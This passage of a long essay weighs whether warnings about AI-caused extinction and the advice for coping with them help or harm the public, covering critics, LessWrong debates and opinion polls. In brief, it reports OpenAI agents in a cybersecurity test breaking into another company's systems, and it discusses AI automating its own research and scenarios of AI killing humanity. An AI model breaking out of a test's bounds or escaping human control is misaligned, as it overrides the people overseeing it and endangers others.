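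Barak wrote that young people should hold governments and companies, including his own, to the task of preparing for the worst, so he wasn't asking them to do the companies' work. That largely answers the objection, though readers understandably found it less convincing from him than they would have from Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence at all. Even if governments do everything right, a treaty might take years to negotiate, and individuals will have to cope with the fear in the meantime.

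### Whether calm speakers seem insincere

People judge a warning partly by the mood of the person who gives it. If a neighbor mentioned pleasantly that your house was on fire, you might not believe him. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there was "a general missing mood" about the future of AI, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. AI companies talk of building, within a few years, systems that would make all human mental work economically redundant. Bourgon found that alarming even without the risk of losing control of AI, and he evidently thought the public mood didn't match it. Critics fear that coping advice makes this mismatch worse, because a speaker who talks about extinction and then about enjoying the weekend doesn't seem to believe the warning.

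Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how a speaker's calm could make a warning of extinction seem less sincere. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A listener initially thinks the speaker is as likely to be sincere as insincere. She expects 30% of sincere speakers to appear calm, because most people who expected to die would be visibly upset, and 70% of insincere speakers to appear calm. Out of 100 speakers of each kind, 30 sincere and 70 insincere ones would appear calm. When she sees that this speaker is calm, her estimate of the probability that he is sincere therefore falls from 50% to 30%.

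Now suppose that speakers explain their calm. They say they have known about the danger for years, were frightened at first, and work better this way. Sincere speakers no longer feel they have to look frightened, so 60% of them appear calm. The listener would then expect 60 calm sincere speakers and 70 calm insincere ones. The probability that a calm speaker is sincere is therefore 60 out of 130, or about 46%, so the explanation has undone most of the damage.

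A speaker's sacrifice can help even more. Assume that 20% of sincere speakers but only 2% of insincere ones have given up something valuable because of their beliefs, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic before any of his equity vested. Assume also that calm people make such sacrifices as often as frightened people do. Finally, suppose the listener would put the risk of extinction at 20% if she knew the speaker was sincere and at 2% if she knew he wasn't.

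| What the listener knows about the speaker | Probability that he is sincere | Her estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about his mood | 50% | 11% |
| He is calm and hasn't explained why | 30% | 7% |
| He is calm, and speakers usually explain why | 46% | 10% |
| He is calm and hasn't explained why, but has made a sacrifice | 81% | 17% |

The critics are therefore right that calm can make a danger look smaller, by about a third in this example. The effect would disappear if calm were equally common among sincere and insincere speakers. Patients don't take an oncologist's calm as a sign that a tumor is harmless, because they know that oncologists speak calmly about deadly tumors too. The public has no such experience with people who warn about AI. Yudkowsky's account of how he stays sane may help a little, because it shows that a person can be calm and still think extinction is very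 likely.

The response to Barak's post shows the limits of explanation. He gave his reasons at length, but many commenters objected to the title, because "You will be OK" is a claim of fact and most of the post was advice. One proposed "act like you will be OK" instead. On January 1, Barak added a long explanation that separated a prediction from a working hypothesis. He predicts that AI will most likely vastly improve most people's lives, which is reassurance. His working hypothesis is a coping message, since he thinks people should live from day to day as if they will be OK, even though they might not be. Barak admitted that a longer title would have been more accurate, but he kept the short one, so anyone who sees only the title gets the reassurance.

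That post does make the danger look smaller, but mainly because its author thinks the danger is smaller than many of his readers think it is. Critics should separate that belief from the effect of his tone. A commenter also suspected that AI companies select for extreme optimism, in which case an employee's calm is weak evidence that the danger is small. Another argued that if the companies do attract optimists, it is more striking that so many well-informed people inside them are deeply worried.

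### Panicking and then calling a senator

A speaker could try to avoid the problem by not being calm. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman did this in November 2026 with an essay and then a video, both called "Yes, you should panic about AI". He had believed the skeptics for years, and thought the young researchers he met who had devoted their careers to rogue AI were wasting their talent. Bregman (2026) explains that he changed his mind by comparing predictions. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron and found that all but one were wrong, but Kokotajlo had predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

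Kokotajlo later led the work on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which companies automate AI research and, in 2030, an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Bregman thinks the world is five months ahead of this scenario. He cites an investigation in which the research group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that roughly 80% of the speedup came from the AI itself. This is good evidence that people should listen to Kokotajlo about how fast AI will improve, but weaker evidence about whether AI will then kill everyone, a separate prediction that nobody can check in advance.

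The video ends by urging viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organizations and talk to other people. Kevin Foster, who writes a newsletter on current events, calls this "a ludicrous ending" in *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (2026). He can't reconcile a world that is "toast" with phoning a senator to ask for a list of AI regulations. He thinks the German and Italian anarchists who took up arms against fascism in Spain in the 1930s would laugh at Bregman's list. If people really believed that AI was about to kill everyone, he asks, wouldn't they be attacking the companies' headquarters?

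Foster argues that the people who warn of the danger don't act as if they believe in it, and he notes that frightening videos get views. He doesn't claim to know whether the danger is real, but he doubted the warning because the proposed response didn't match the size of the danger. Bregman's alarmed tone therefore didn't protect him from the suspicion that calm speakers face.

His comparison rests on the false assumption that a bigger danger calls for more drastic personal action. Violence against AI companies would be wrong. It would also be useless, because other companies and countries would keep developing AI and the campaign for a ban would lose much of the public support it needs. Nearly everything that could stop the race has to go through governments, which citizens influence by fairly undramatic means.

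Rob Wiblin, of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, had argued for those means a few days earlier in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026). He writes that politicians are very scared of public opinion, and especially of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. He thinks the US government could stop the race without much difficulty if it made that a top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex machines. He notes that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already believe AI companies are moving too quickly to be safe. But the issue isn't yet extremely important to them, and a phone call is one way to show a politician that it has become so.

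The call feels so inadequate because it changes the caller's own chance of survival too little to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that a million callers together reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each caller's share is a reduction of one in 100 million, but across 8 billion people that saves 80 lives in expectation. Ten minutes on the phone would then be one of the most useful things most people ever do, even though it would still feel absurd.

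Bregman answers with the example of temperance activists, who got a constitutional amendment banning alcohol through the US Congress. In a passage from his BBC Reith Lectures, carried in the Otago Daily Times' *Tempering the power of the machine*, he says he expects that a small group of citizens could start something similar against AI. Stanford's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine* quotes his warning to Silicon Valley that "you're awakening a dragon". The temperance example is encouraging about what ordinary people can achieve, but less so about how long it takes. That movement needed most of a century, and Bregman's viewers have just heard that they might have five years. Foster doubts that Americans could organize a mass movement against AI at all.

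Foster still found a gap in the video. It tells people to panic and then gives them a list of chores, without explaining how someone in a panic is supposed to do them or why they are a sensible response to the end of the world. A coping message could fill that gap by explaining that a person can do a small, useful thing about an enormous danger and then go back to the rest of the day while still believing the danger is real.

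### Whether comfort makes people stop trying

The remaining worry is that people who feel better will do less. In Elon University's announcement, Alf Rehn, a professor of design management who answered the university's questionnaire, warned of a resilience that "looks like stability but is actually surrender". Critics of Cold War civil-defense films had a similar fear about advice that made nuclear war seem manageable. A commenter who used to work with hospice patients told Barak that his post was "a recipe for denialism", and that when such attitudes dominate, business as usual continues, often with catastrophic results.

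The same commenter had noticed that the hospice patients most at peace were usually those who had most fully accepted that they would die. This is a problem for advocates of coping help, some of whom recommend acceptance. Acceptance suits hospice patients because they can't be cured, but humanity may still be able to avoid extinction, and accepting it too early could help bring it about. Advice that treats extinction as inevitable can therefore do harm even though it makes the danger look larger, since people have little reason to lobby against something they think can't be stopped.

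*For Every Ailment*, a speech for the winter gathering Secular Solstice, shows how easily good personal advice can go wrong in this way. It begins with an old rhyme that tells people to look for a remedy if there is one and otherwise to "never mind it". Like Duleba, the speaker puts existential risk mostly in the "can't-control bucket", which calls for acceptance. That is accurate for almost any single listener. But if a million people sort the problem this way and stop there, they never make the million phone calls they could have made, and they give up the control they had as a group.

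If Wiblin is right that most people already agree that AI is dangerous and just don't care enough about it, this is a serious concern, because anything that makes them care less does harm. The advice needs a third category, for problems that one person can't solve but many people can. Someone facing such a problem should do their share and then stop blaming themselves for the rest. Barak's example of seat belts is similar, because a driver puts one on and then stops thinking about crashes. A commenter objected that people take precautions against risks far below 50%, and Barak agreed that they should do so wherever they have some control.

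Frightened people don't necessarily do more than calm ones. Another commenter under Barak's post thinks that AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, but finds that feeling this deeply is "very counterproductive for my actually reducing x-risk". The commenter had the impression that the most despairing climate activists were also less effective, because they dismissed real progress, lost working time to distress and fought among themselves. A third person objected that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone, so people who believe it will may have poor judgment in general, which could explain their failures better than their fear does. If AI really is likely to kill everyone, people who fear it needn't have the same poor judgment. Experiments on whether hope weakens motivation are a better guide than impressions of activists.

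Advocates can write advice that is hard to mistake for reassurance. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* states the danger in full and rejects any method that depends on deliberate distraction or doublethink. In it, Ruby admits that it feels weird to talk about flourishing in a world heading for destruction, and aims only for the "healthiest you can be given the circumstances". A parent who had just watched Bregman's video might need something shorter: "I think there's a one in five chance that AI kills us all. Only governments can stop it, so I call my senator every month. Then I go and coach my daughter's soccer team, because worrying during practice wouldn't help." Each sentence answers one of the critics' complaints, but a listener who catches only the part about soccer will be as misled as someone who reads only Barak's title.

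## The case that the warnings themselves are the harm

Krueger and Duleba disagree about comfort, but both believe the warning, and many people don't. If AI is not going to kill everyone, a father who lies awake over it is suffering for nothing, and the kindest response is to tell him so. Most people who argue this way are critics of the AI industry who think the extinction claim is poorly supported and helps the companies. A few belong to the AI safety community and accept that the danger may be real, but they think the fear often has another source and does harm of its own.

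### Debunking as a form of help

Nine days after Coxon resigned, three critics of the industry published a reading list for anxious people, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026). They wrote that friends, neighbors and relatives were asking them what was going on, hoping to "maybe get some reassurance". The list opens with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's own book, *The AI Con*, in which they call the evidence for the doom scenarios thin or even nonexistent. They also argue that people who dread superintelligence and people who long for it both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is bound to arrive. Readers who give up that belief can also stop dreading superintelligence.

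Much of the list covers the idea's origins, including a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects the pursuit of human-level AI to eugenics. It also includes books on resisting AI and organizing tech workers, which offer other ways to act for readers who stop worrying about extinction.

By the definitions used here, this is reassurance, which is fine if the danger really is small. In that case it would even be better than the coping essays, because Duleba's readers would otherwise spend months grieving for a future they were never going to lose. But it helps only the people it convinces. Someone who works through the list and still puts the risk at 5% will have learned some history but will be about as frightened as before.

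In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, tells the CNN host and everyone else not to worry about extinction by 2030. He thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse. But his reassurance covers less than half of the decade that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for.

Marcus defends Coxon, a former employee, against invented stories about his career and politics. He says Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies think, but has less authority on whether they are right. Philip Ball makes a similar complaint in his Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He describes Hinton telling the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has "groomed" the public for years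 to react like that, by presenting its founders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand.

He is right that building a chatbot doesn't make anyone an expert on extinction. But he says the real counterargument is about the framing, not the probabilities, which doesn't much help a frightened parent. She may accept everything he says about how the story spread and still want to know whether it is true.

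Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the research literature in *AI going rogue?* and reached a similar view. They want people to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how institutions use AI, since any future with AI has to start from there. That advice is sensible for most technologies, but it is harder to accept when the worst outcome is that everyone dies.

### Whether doom sells AI

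Many critics think the warnings are also advertising. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their work could end humanity are saying that it is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise holds that such stories generate press and impress investors. (The website Zeteo ran that essay as a pair with one by Soares, who argued the opposite.)

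Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of this case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He says the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because people will assume that an AI able to wipe out civilization can also handle their work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares at valuations around a trillion dollars, and a company worth that much needs an astonishing product. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he says the risks can be real even if the warnings help sales.

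A financial motive is a good reason to trust a speaker less, but it isn't evidence about the danger itself. Suppose a roofer says that your roof is about to collapse and offers to replace it. You might ignore his opinion because he would make money if you believed him, but you would be foolish to conclude that the roof is sound. To find out, you would have it inspected by somebody who doesn't sell roofs.

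Some of the warnings about AI don't look like a sales pitch. Soares and Yudkowsky want the product banned. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. The warnings are also older than the sales pitch. Ball himself points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

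Some of Serazio's own evidence counts slightly against his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Companies advertised AI as a way to organize book clubs and write children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sold AI to the public, it should appear in the ads. Fear may still help sell AI to investors, though none of these critics measures whether it does.

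The marketing theory also implies that executives should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon reported the reverse. Some of what the companies ask for would hurt their business. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic as wanting the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. A critic can fairly reply that companies risk nothing by asking for a pause that depends on every competitor agreeing. So these statements are only weak evidence of sincerity.

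Critics add that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, a claim that researchers have tested in experiments.

### What the companies reported about AI research

Some critics rely on a factual claim that is easier to check. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) considers recursive self-improvement (RSI), the idea that AI systems could keep building better successors. "Evidence of RSI? There is none," he writes. He uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power. He also says that companies have long warned about losing control of AI, and that this has not happened.

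He was already out of date about control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (Bender and colleagues recommend an article that disputes whether the models "escaped containment".) A fair amount of evidence about self-improvement also existed when he wrote, and more appeared within weeks.

Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude, its AI, then examined how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's share of the work on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By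 August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work with full autonomy.

A skeptic will notice that the company used its own product to grade that product, shortly before selling shares. OpenAI has the same conflict of interest, but its results are less flattering. In November, it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) on how well its agents did real research tasks. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks, which involve the software for running models. OpenAI would probably have left out the last figure if it only wanted to look powerful.

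METR, the outside research group whose findings Bregman cites, had more access than any journalist. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists other limits. The estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

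Jones is therefore wrong that there is no evidence. AI is helping people build better AI, probably quite a lot. Nobody has shown that the process can run without people, and OpenAI said in September that its staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The evidence supports one step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and a critic can still reject the others.

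### Fear that began somewhere else

Michael Smith, who writes on LessWrong as Valentine, knows the AI safety community from the inside. He helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on clear thinking, and left in 2018. In his profile, he says he later realized he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

Valentine's 2022 post "Here's the exit" argues that an addiction starts with a feeling that a person can't bear. The person covers it up with something like alcohol whenever it comes back, so the cause never goes away. Valentine thinks some readers of LessWrong use thinking about AI doom in the same way, to cover up an old pain that has nothing to do with AI. In his view, strategizing about extinction makes the pain feel like a fact about the world and gives them something urgent and rather thrilling to do.

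He proposes a test based on the fact that a racing heart prepares the body to fight or run within minutes. If someone's heart races over AI, and nothing they could do in the next few minutes would save them, their body is reacting to a danger that isn't present. His remedy is to stop, notice the physical fear for a few seconds, and go back to whatever one was doing. With practice the fear becomes bearable without the distraction. He says repeatedly that he isn't denying the danger from AI, but he claims that people can't usefully work on it until they are "sober", and that trying sooner makes matters worse.

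Readers disputed nearly every step of the argument. One imagined being locked in a room where he would die of thirst in a few days unless he found the five-digit code for the door. The danger would be real even though his survival wouldn't depend on the next few minutes. Another reader answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help him open the lock. That seems right, but it supports only a more modest version of Valentine's point, that panic may be useless to someone worried about AI without being a sign that they have misjudged anything.

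Others said he had wrongly assumed that everyone was like him. Several still expected AI to wipe out humanity but didn't recognize in themselves the feelings he described. One complained that the argument could be used against anything people care about, since a Red Sox fan who objected to it would only be proving how addicted he was. The most useful criticism was that people don't have to choose between being ruled by their fears and being free of them. People have probably done most of the good work in history while partly ruled by their fears and partly working on them, and someone who waits until they have dealt with every old emotional wound may never start.

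But some readers recognized themselves in the post. One said it would once have been "tremendously good advice" for them, and added that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Both can hold if the theory is true of some people, because the source of a fear doesn't determine whether the danger is real. A woman whose father died young of a heart attack may worry about every twinge in her chest because of him, but her doctor should still listen to her heart. Like Ruby's remark about depression, though, the theory is a reason to be cautious about some very high estimates of p(doom).

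### A date for calming down

Valentine tried again, more gently, in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (June 2025). It suggests that if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did when he was writing, people should pause and rethink their focus on doom. He calls this a kind of "stop loss order", after the standing instruction investors give to sell a share if its price falls too far.

Valentine's parents told him that every generation has its end of the world. When they were young, experts warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Later warnings were about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar. His father thought that people who can't face their own deaths expect the whole world to die instead. Valentine suspects the cause is a distress from infancy that people can express only by describing how terrible everything is. When several such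 people meet, they confirm one another's horror, and nobody gets the comfort they wanted. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. He admits that he doesn't know whether any of this is true.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the same point about history, concluding that the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply. The record does show that people are prone to such fears, but it is weaker evidence that the next one is false. Any list of past extinction predictions will contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Some predictions of disaster also failed because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, partly because of the warnings.

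Valentine also makes a practical argument, separate from his claims about childhood. Frightening people makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house, he argues, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, alarm only exhausts them. He thinks the AI safety community has tried to scare people into action for about twenty years, with unclear results. This may even have sped up AI development, since he believes his own organization helped inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. He has also seen fear make people ruthless and willing to dismiss outsiders as "NPCs", the background characters in a video game.

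He would rather give people something to hope for. Taking a toxic marker away from a toddler who is about to chew on it leads to a tantrum, but offering a colorful whisk instead often works. He would like the community to describe a future it wants as clearly as it describes the one it fears.

In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the main objection was to the date. One reader said that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts expected the critical period to be around 2032 to 2037, so about 80% of the predictions on record would survive an uneventful 2028. Valentine replied that he hadn't known that. Getting through to 2028 safely would also settle little. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks that, even if the catastrophe is coming, there is an 80% chance that nothing terrible will have happened by January 2028. If nothing has, their estimate should fall only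 to about 17%.

Another commenter thought the advice was backwards, and that people should relax now and work harder as the danger gets closer. Several asked why anyone who needed to calm down should wait two and a half years to do it. Valentine replied that he would also have preferred people to calm down right away, but hadn't thought they would agree to it. One commenter pointed out that by waiting, people would learn when superintelligence might arrive but very little about how dangerous it would be, and that building it to find out could cause the very disaster they feared.

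The post did get some support. One reader argued that when AI might arrive matters to strategy, but that people talk about it far more than its importance warrants, as one would expect if the subject met an emotional need.

Valentine asked how anyone could tell a situation that was really getting worse from one that only felt worse. METR's assessment is a partial answer because it relies on benchmarks and company data rather than on how anxious people are. METR found that progress was speeding up, so January 2028 will probably not feel much like June 2025, and it seems unlikely that anyone will carry out Valentine's stop loss order in the form he proposed.

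### The mood of the times

In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, the historian and philosopher Émile Torres (2026) describes an "existential mood", a term that covers both a whole society's fears and a single reader's. It is a public mood that comes from the answers people take for granted to questions such as whether humans could go extinct, how likely that is, whether it could happen soon and what might cause it.

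Torres writes that for most of Western history, nearly everyone thought humanity was indestructible. Christians believed that people had immortal souls and a part in God's plan, so they thought humanity could not die out. That changed in the 19th century, after physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics in the early 1850s and saw that the Earth would someday become uninhabitable. By 1903 the philosopher Bertrand Russell was lamenting that all human achievement would be buried in the ruins of the universe.

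This history makes it harder to believe that technology companies simply invented the present mood, as Ball's word "groomed" suggests, though they may well have used it. It also shows that a mood can rest on a true belief and still be a poor guide to life. The physicists were right, but the end they foresaw was so far away that nobody alive had reason to worry about it. An existential mood is reasonable only if the danger is real and fairly close.

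Torres doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because Torres distrusts the people who give the warning and their vision of the future but doesn't tell readers that extinction is a fantasy. Torres's paper with Gebru is on Bender's reading list, and Arc mentions Torres's highly critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the review, Torres points out that the two men still think a benevolent superintelligence might be possible one day. But Torres also thinks the world's predicament has been getting worse since about 2017, and that the decline is accelerating.

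### How large the risk would have to be

A warning can hurt people and still be right. Doctors don't withdraw a cancer diagnosis because it distresses the patient. But if the diagnosis was wrong, the patient suffered for nothing. So whether warnings about AI do more harm than good depends heavily on how likely extinction is.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a warning frightens 100 million people, and each loses the equivalent of five weeks of good life to worry, or about 10 million years in total. Suppose the warning also leads governments to act, and their action removes one-thousandth of whatever extinction risk there is. If the world's 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, extinction would destroy 320 billion years of life. Suppose, too, that help in coping would halve the distress without making anyone less active.

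| Risk of extinction | Years of life the warning saves | Net effect without coping help | Net effect with coping help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 32,000 | −10 million | −5 million |
| 1% | 3.2 million | −6.8 million | −1.8 million |
| 5% | 16 million | +6 million | +11 million |
| 20% | 64 million | +54 million | +59 million |

Under these assumptions, the warning does more good than harm if the chance of extinction is above about 3%. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5%, is above that threshold. If the chance is instead 0.01% or less, as LeCun estimates, Bender and colleagues are clearly right, and debunking is the best help anyone could offer.

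The argument for coping help hardly depends on the risk, since the help adds 5 million years in every row. The argument against it depends on the risk to some extent, because lost activity does more harm when there is more to prevent. At a 20% risk, the help would do net harm if it made the warning 8% less effective, while at 5% the warning would have to become 31% less effective. But critics of coping help still need to show that comfort makes people less active, which no estimate of p(doom) can establish.

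Valentine's position depends less than Bender's on how large the risk is. He grants that the danger may be real but doubts that fear reduces it. If he is right, frightening 100 million people saves no one, whether the risk is 20% or 0.01%.

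## How much distress the warnings cause

The argument that extinction warnings do more harm than good depends partly on how many people they hurt, and how badly. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but their answers don't measure this harm. People can believe that AI might destroy humanity without worrying about it, worry without being distressed, and be distressed without the distress impairing their sleep, work or relationships.

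Polls have mostly measured whether people believe AI could cause human extinction and whether they worry about it, but distress and impairment cause most of the harm. Someone who answers "somewhat likely" in an online poll has a belief, and perhaps nothing more. A person who keeps coming back to the subject is worried, one whose stomach turns whenever AI is on the news is distressed, and one who stops going to work because he no longer sees the point is impaired.

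### Believing that AI could kill everyone

In October 2025, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to an anonymous blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of them thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that people would lose control of AI.

Another answer makes it doubtful that most people in the country really expect AI to kill them. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the same sample thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since 53% and 61% add up to 114%, at least 14% must have given both answers. The two beliefs don't quite contradict each other, because people could use an AI less intelligent than they are to build a terrible weapon. But some respondents probably call anything that sounds plausible "somewhat likely".

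Two polls in 2026 used different wording and got very different results. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters about three months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for POLITICO in the week after the resignation. A third poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, measured concern instead of belief.

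| Poll | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| POLITICO | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

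Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% could reasonably tell POLITICO that the risk is moderate and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, so the two polls don't show that belief in extinction more than doubled over the summer. In the POLITICO poll, 26% of people chose "moderate", 20% chose "significant" and 17% thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain. Without the people who chose "moderate", the total falls to 37%.

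Most of the people who expected extinction didn't treat it as urgent. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues, while about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. Only 6% of all voters named AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Rising prices already affect them, and in the Yahoo/YouGov survey 38% of people were very concerned about being able to afford groceries.

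Journalists often report beliefs as if they were feelings. POLITICO's pollsters asked how large the risk was, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes the result accurately. Common Dreams described the same 63% as afraid in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and two days later Landymore (2026) ran under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Some of them may well be terrified, but a smoker can believe that cigarettes will probably kill him without feeling terror.

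### Worrying about it

Quinnipiac's figure is the best recent measure of worry. In its poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) gives the sample as 1,202 people. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. So the loss of control that Soares and Yudkowsky warn about isn't the main worry for most people, although CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about AI models harming people on their own.

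The wording probably raised Quinnipiac's numbers, because almost anything could "potentially threaten" human survival. When YouGov asked in a separate survey how concerned people were that any technology would cause the end of the human race, only 14% were very concerned, 24 points fewer than in Quinnipiac's poll. AI is a technology, so concern about all technologies should be at least as high as concern about AI alone. The two surveys had different samples, and opinion may have changed between them, but the gap suggests that many of Quinnipiac's "very concerned" people would have expressed less concern if asked about AI causing the end of the human race.

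YouGov has asked about AI ending the human race since 2023, when 46% of adults were concerned, 19% of them very and 27% somewhat. By the end of 2024 the total had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, even though AI had improved a great deal. YouGov (2025) then found that it was rising again. Worry about extinction can evidently fade for a year or more without the danger going away.

Much of the later increase was among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% to 44%). Both groups could have read the same warnings, so the warnings may be only part of the cause. Liberals may also have become more worried because they distrust AI companies or the government that is supposed to control those companies.

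It is therefore hard to say how much worry Coxon's posts caused. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a poll that ended twelve days after he resigned. It found that 39% of people thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier, in August. The poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin on the difference between them is roughly four points, so opinion may not have changed. Despite the headline, these figures measure opinion of AI's effect on society, and people can hold a negative opinion without being anxious.

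The most alarming comparison comes from Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* that fear of AI harming politics ranked third and fear of AI harming the economy ranked seventh, both ahead of fear that a loved one would become seriously ill. Neither AI fear is about extinction. The ranking also depends on what people are thinking about when they answer. Most people don't have a sick relative on a given day, and those who do would surely find the illness harder to bear than the thought of AI in an election campaign.

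### Looking for distress

Pollsters can find distress only by asking people what has happened to them. The Yahoo/YouGov survey did this for the government shutdown then under way, and 32% of adults reported that it had caused them more stress or uncertainty. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) let people pick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI. The strongest feelings that large numbers of people chose were caution (54%) and concern (47%), which are milder than dread.

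KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) cites a more direct figure, that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI, and recommends coping techniques such as journaling and challenging negative thoughts. The figure comes from Thriveworks, which sells therapy and so has a financial reason to find widespread anxiety. It also covers anxiety about AI in general, which would include fear of losing a job to a chatbot. The figure may be roughly right, but it is too weak to rely on.

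Even researchers with no commercial interest have had trouble measuring dread about AI. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They used an existing questionnaire with 13 yes-or-no items about death, fate, emptiness, guilt, condemnation and the meaning of life, and began each item with the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development". They reported that 96% of participants feared death and 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness.

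These rates can't measure fear of AI, because 143 of the 300 participants said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. People worry about death regardless of AI. The study had no comparison group that answered the questionnaire without the extra words, so it can't show how much AI added to that worry.

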